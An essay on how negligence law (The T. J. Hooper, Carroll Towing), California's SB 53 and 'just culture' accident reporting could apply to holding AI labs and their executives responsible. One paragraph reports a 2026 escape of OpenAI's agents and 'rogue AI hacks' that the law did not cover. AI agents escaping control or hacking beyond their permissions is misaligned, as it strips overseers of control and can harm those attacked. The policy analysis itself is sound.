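Judges have had to decide how to treat defendants who were no more careless than the rest of their industry. In the tugboat case *The T. J. Hooper*, which Judge Learned Hand decided (1932), the tugs had missed the storm warning, and the barges they were towing leaked and had pumps that failed. Neither side could escape liability by blaming the other. The tugs and barges were jointly liable to the owners of the lost coal, and each tug's owner had to pay half the damages for the barge its tug was towing.

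The tugs had radios, but these belonged to the crew, were "partly a toy", and didn't work. Four other tows on the same route took shelter, and at least some of their masters had heard the forecast. Only one company on the coast routinely supplied its tugs with radios. According to Whitney's abridged text of *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand thought that one company was enough to show that the others had been too slack. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

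This reasoning makes it risky for a lab to rely on industry custom once a competitor has adopted something better. If Anthropic can give outside evaluators desks and laptops, other labs will struggle to argue that it can't be done. Because a working radio was cheap, the case is a good guide to inexpensive precautions but a poor one to the most expensive, such as a six-month pause.

Hand later offered a way to take the burden of precautions into account. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke adrift and sank, he wrote that a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the harm's size (L), or B < P × L.

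Suppose better outside testing would cost a lab $200 million and cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The expected saving is 0.1 percent of $500 billion, or $500 million, so the lab would be negligent to skip the testing. Now suppose the delay would also lose the lab $400 million in sales to rivals. If a court counted those lost sales, the burden would be $600 million and skipping the tests would no longer be negligent. But if every lab had to do the same testing, none would lose sales to faster rivals, and the burden would fall back to $200 million.

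On this approach, competition is a consideration to weigh against the danger. It can sometimes change the judgment, but not when the possible harm is as large as extinction.

### What AI laws make executives answer for

The best-known American AI safety law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires much less than this. Under the act, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

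*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the changes. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. False statements became exempt if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

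A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The penalty also falls on the company, so no executive has to pay it personally. Under American financial law, by contrast, chief executives of public companies have had to certify their financial reports since the Enron scandal, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Nobody at a lab has to certify a safety report on those terms. The European Union's AI Act also penalizes companies, but its fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

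SB 53 mostly holds labs to promises they write themselves. A lab could put a competitor clause in its framework, lower its safeguards when a rival did, and still be following the framework. OpenAI voluntarily left its clause out of the document it wrote for California. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the state's law sets no standard a model must meet before release.

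In 2026, California's SB 53 turned out not to cover the escape of OpenAI's agents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. Legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which makes it harder to learn from near misses. NASA would have had little to report about its O-rings under such a rule until Challenger exploded.

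New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Another California law, SB 813, lets labs hire state-approved auditors. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lab's liability. A lab that refused an audit might have to explain why to a jury, much as the tug owners had to explain their broken radios.

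### Blame and reporting

Many safety researchers would be uneasy about this focus on blame. If people expect to be punished for mistakes, they hide them, and the organisation learns nothing until there is an accident. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason proposed a "just culture", in which people can report errors safely but everyone understands that recklessness and deliberate harm remain punishable.

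NASA runs one of the best-known examples, a system that has let pilots, controllers and mechanics report aviation mistakes confidentially since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received well over a million reports, and it is hard to believe that so many people would have written in if they could have lost their licence for it. Nobody can say exactly how many crashes the system has prevented.

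Sidney Dekker makes a more radical objection in *Why we need new accident models*. He examines Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out. All 88 people aboard died. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing such mechanisms every 300 to 350 flight hours. The airline industry lengthened the interval step by step, and by 1996 it was about 2,550 hours at Alaska. Each extension seemed reasonable, and the regulator agreed when the airline also lengthened the time between checks for wear. Dekker attributes this kind of drift to scarcity and competition, and describes it as "normal people doing normal work".

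Even a just culture wouldn't have caught the problem, he argues, because mechanics don't report what they do every night. This is a strong reason not to punish the last mechanic who greased the screw, but a weaker reason to excuse the people who approved the longer intervals, since they could have compared the new interval with the original one.

Reason recommended a "substitution test" for deciding whom to punish. Investigators ask whether a similarly qualified colleague in the same position would have done the same thing. If so, punishing the person is probably pointless. The test works well for a mechanic on a lift truck in the rain, or for an engineer who has one night to review a model. It would be far too generous to a chief executive. Most other chief executives might well have raced too, so the test would excuse them all, a result Hand refused to accept for tug owners. An executive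 also has much more control than a mechanic or an engineer over the conditions in which everyone else works.

Investigators can learn a lot without punishing anyone, but they need to establish who decided what. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for avoiding this. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". The report therefore contained sentences such as "information was not shared", so readers who wanted to prevent the next failure couldn't tell whose job to change.

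After an AI accident, investigators could promise confidentiality to the engineer who reported the fault and still publish the name of the executive who set the release date. They would get the engineer's report more easily if everyone at the lab knew about this policy in advance.
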